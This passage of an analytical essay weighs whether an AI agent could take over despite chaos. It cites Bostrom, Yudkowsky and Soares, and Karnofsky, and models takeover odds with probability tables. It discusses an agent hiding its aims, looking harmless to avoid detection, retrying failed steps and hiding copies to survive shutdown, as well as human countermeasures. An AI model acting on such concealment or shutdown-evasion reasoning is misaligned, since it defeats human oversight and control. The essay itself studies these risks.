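- AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

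The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. The best AI systems have caught up with strong human forecasters without clearly passing them. This could be because both are near the limit, or because AI systems are improving steadily and happen to be level with people in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't specified exactly how large an advantage would count as meaningful.

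Nobody has properly tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. AI models have changed strangers' opinions more than champion debaters did, so human persuaders were not close to the limit in that task. But participants give up little when they report a new opinion or donate part of a small bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that tests like these provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. A proper test would involve asking people to give up something they valued, and it would be hard to run ethically.

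Even if both predictions are right, an agent could still gain power in many ways. It doesn't have to persuade an engineer to act against her interests if it can pay her well for work that looks harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and it works differently from commercial AI. Some of the most direct routes to a takeover involve weapons, so their essay doesn't rule these out.

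### Why a superintelligence might win anyway

Those who fear a takeover reply that an AI system only has to do better than the people who oppose it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that it might hide its aims while it is weak and act openly only once it is strong enough to win. He also warns against imagining a superintelligence following a plan with flaws that any human reader can see.

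Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compare an AI takeover to a game of chess against a strong program. An amateur can't predict the program's moves but can be sure that it will win, so an unpredictable course of events can have a predictable result. However, chess has no dice or hidden pieces, and both sides start with equal forces. In backgammon, where luck matters more, a much better player can easily lose a single game. A struggle for power with an AI would involve a great deal of luck, and people would begin with nearly all the land, factories and soldiers.

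An agent could also avoid the most unpredictable routes. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI system says something to its user, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, starting a chain of events that ends with factories making deadly machines. Chaos makes such a plan absurd, and a sensible agent would rent computers, earn money and hire contractors instead if it could, because those steps depend on contracts, software and machines, which people design to behave predictably.

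New technology may help in the same way. Engineers can test a drone thousands of times before a war, so its performance may be much easier to predict than the enemy's decisions. A large enough technical lead can decide a battle despite a lot of friction. But the agent would still have to build the weapons, which requires experiments, materials and factories. All of these take time and may attract attention.

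Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems working together against people could win by their numbers, without being cleverer than we are. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI system with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Limits on prediction hardly affect this argument, because they would apply equally to both sides. The estimate is rough, though, and the copies would need a vast number of computers, which belong to someone and use a lot of electricity.

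Another reply to the argument from chaos is that people have built empires and put astronauts on the Moon, so unpredictability doesn't stop every agent from carrying out ambitious plans. Showing that a superintelligence could do little more than people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue something like this for forecasting and persuasion, but it would be very hard to defend for science and engineering.

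### Many small contests or one long plan

Both sides can support their view with simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a 55% chance of winning each of many separate contests, such as business deals, and needs to win most of them. With 101 contests, it has about an 84% chance of succeeding. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of contests.

| Chance of winning each contest | 1 contest | 11 contests | 101 contests | 1,001 contests |
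|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and a single failure ruins the plan. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Even if each step were 95% likely to succeed, the plan would fail almost two times in three. So an agent that hardly ever fails at a single step may still fail at a long plan, even though a small advantage can make an agent almost sure of winning a long series.

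These figures assume that the results are independent. If hundreds of copies of the same model make the decisions, they may share a fault, just as errors in state polls tend to be in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.1 between the results, 101 contests are equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and the chance of winning most of them falls from 84% to about 62%.

The 20-step plan may also be more likely to succeed than it looks, because an agent can often try again. If it can make a second attempt at any step that fails, each step has a 99% chance of success and the whole plan has an 82% chance. The plan's chances depend most on whether a failed attempt ends it, for example because someone notices and shuts the system down. The next table assumes that the agent can keep trying until it succeeds or someone stops it.

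| Chance that a failed attempt ends the plan | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 12% |

An agent with several plans has a similar advantage. If each of 20 independent plans has a 12% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 92% of the time. That, too, assumes that failures go unnoticed. If the first failure alerted people and they blocked the other plans, the agent's overall chance of success would be only about 12%.

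A takeover would probably combine both patterns. Gaining money, computers, contacts and information is like a long series, since an agent that loses one deal can make another. Seizing control is more like the 20-step plan, because the agent might have to take over communications, disable weapons and stop anyone from cutting off its electricity, all in a short time and against people who by then knew what it was doing. It could shorten this stage by gaining so much beforehand that little remained to seize.

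### When a failure is final or the opponent wakes up

If opponents noticed what the agent was doing, its chances would fall in both patterns. Suppose it has a 55% chance of winning each of the first 20 contests, but people then notice and cut this to 45% for the other 81. Its chance of winning most of the 101 falls from 84% to 27%. In the 20-step plan, suppose people notice halfway through and cut the chance of success at each later step from 90% to 70%. The plan's chance of success then falls from 12% to 1%.

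An agent attempting a takeover would therefore have good reason to look harmless for as long as possible. This is easier if it makes a long series of small gains, each of which may be legal, than if its plan includes an obvious crime. People could make it harder by checking the agent's total holdings as well as each deal, but they would have to do so while they still had the power to act on what they found.

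A long series is much less safe for the agent if a single loss can be final. Suppose one loss in a hundred leads people to shut it down for good. The agent then has about a 54% chance of getting through all 101 contests and winning most of them. If one loss in ten leads to a permanent shutdown, it has only a 1% chance of reaching the end. This gives people a reason to respond to serious failures with severe penalties, for example by permanently withdrawing the access of any system they catch deceiving them.

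Some losses might be final for people too. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that people could not learn from a takeover and do better next time. Suppose the agent wins 55% of the contests, each loss has a 1% chance of being final for the side that suffers it, and the struggle continues until one side suffers a final loss. The agent then wins the struggle 55% of the time. Its small advantage no longer grows with the number of contests, because a single final loss decides the outcome.

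The outcome of such a struggle depends more on how well each side can survive a loss than on who wins more often. If a loss is ten times as likely to be final for the agent as for people, the agent's chance of winning the struggle falls from 55% to 11%. If a loss is ten times as likely to be final for people, it rises to 92%. An agent that runs in one data centre is easy to defeat for good, but hidden copies in many countries would make that harder. People are spread across the world, but they may depend on a few power grids, supply chains and computer systems that an attacker could reach.
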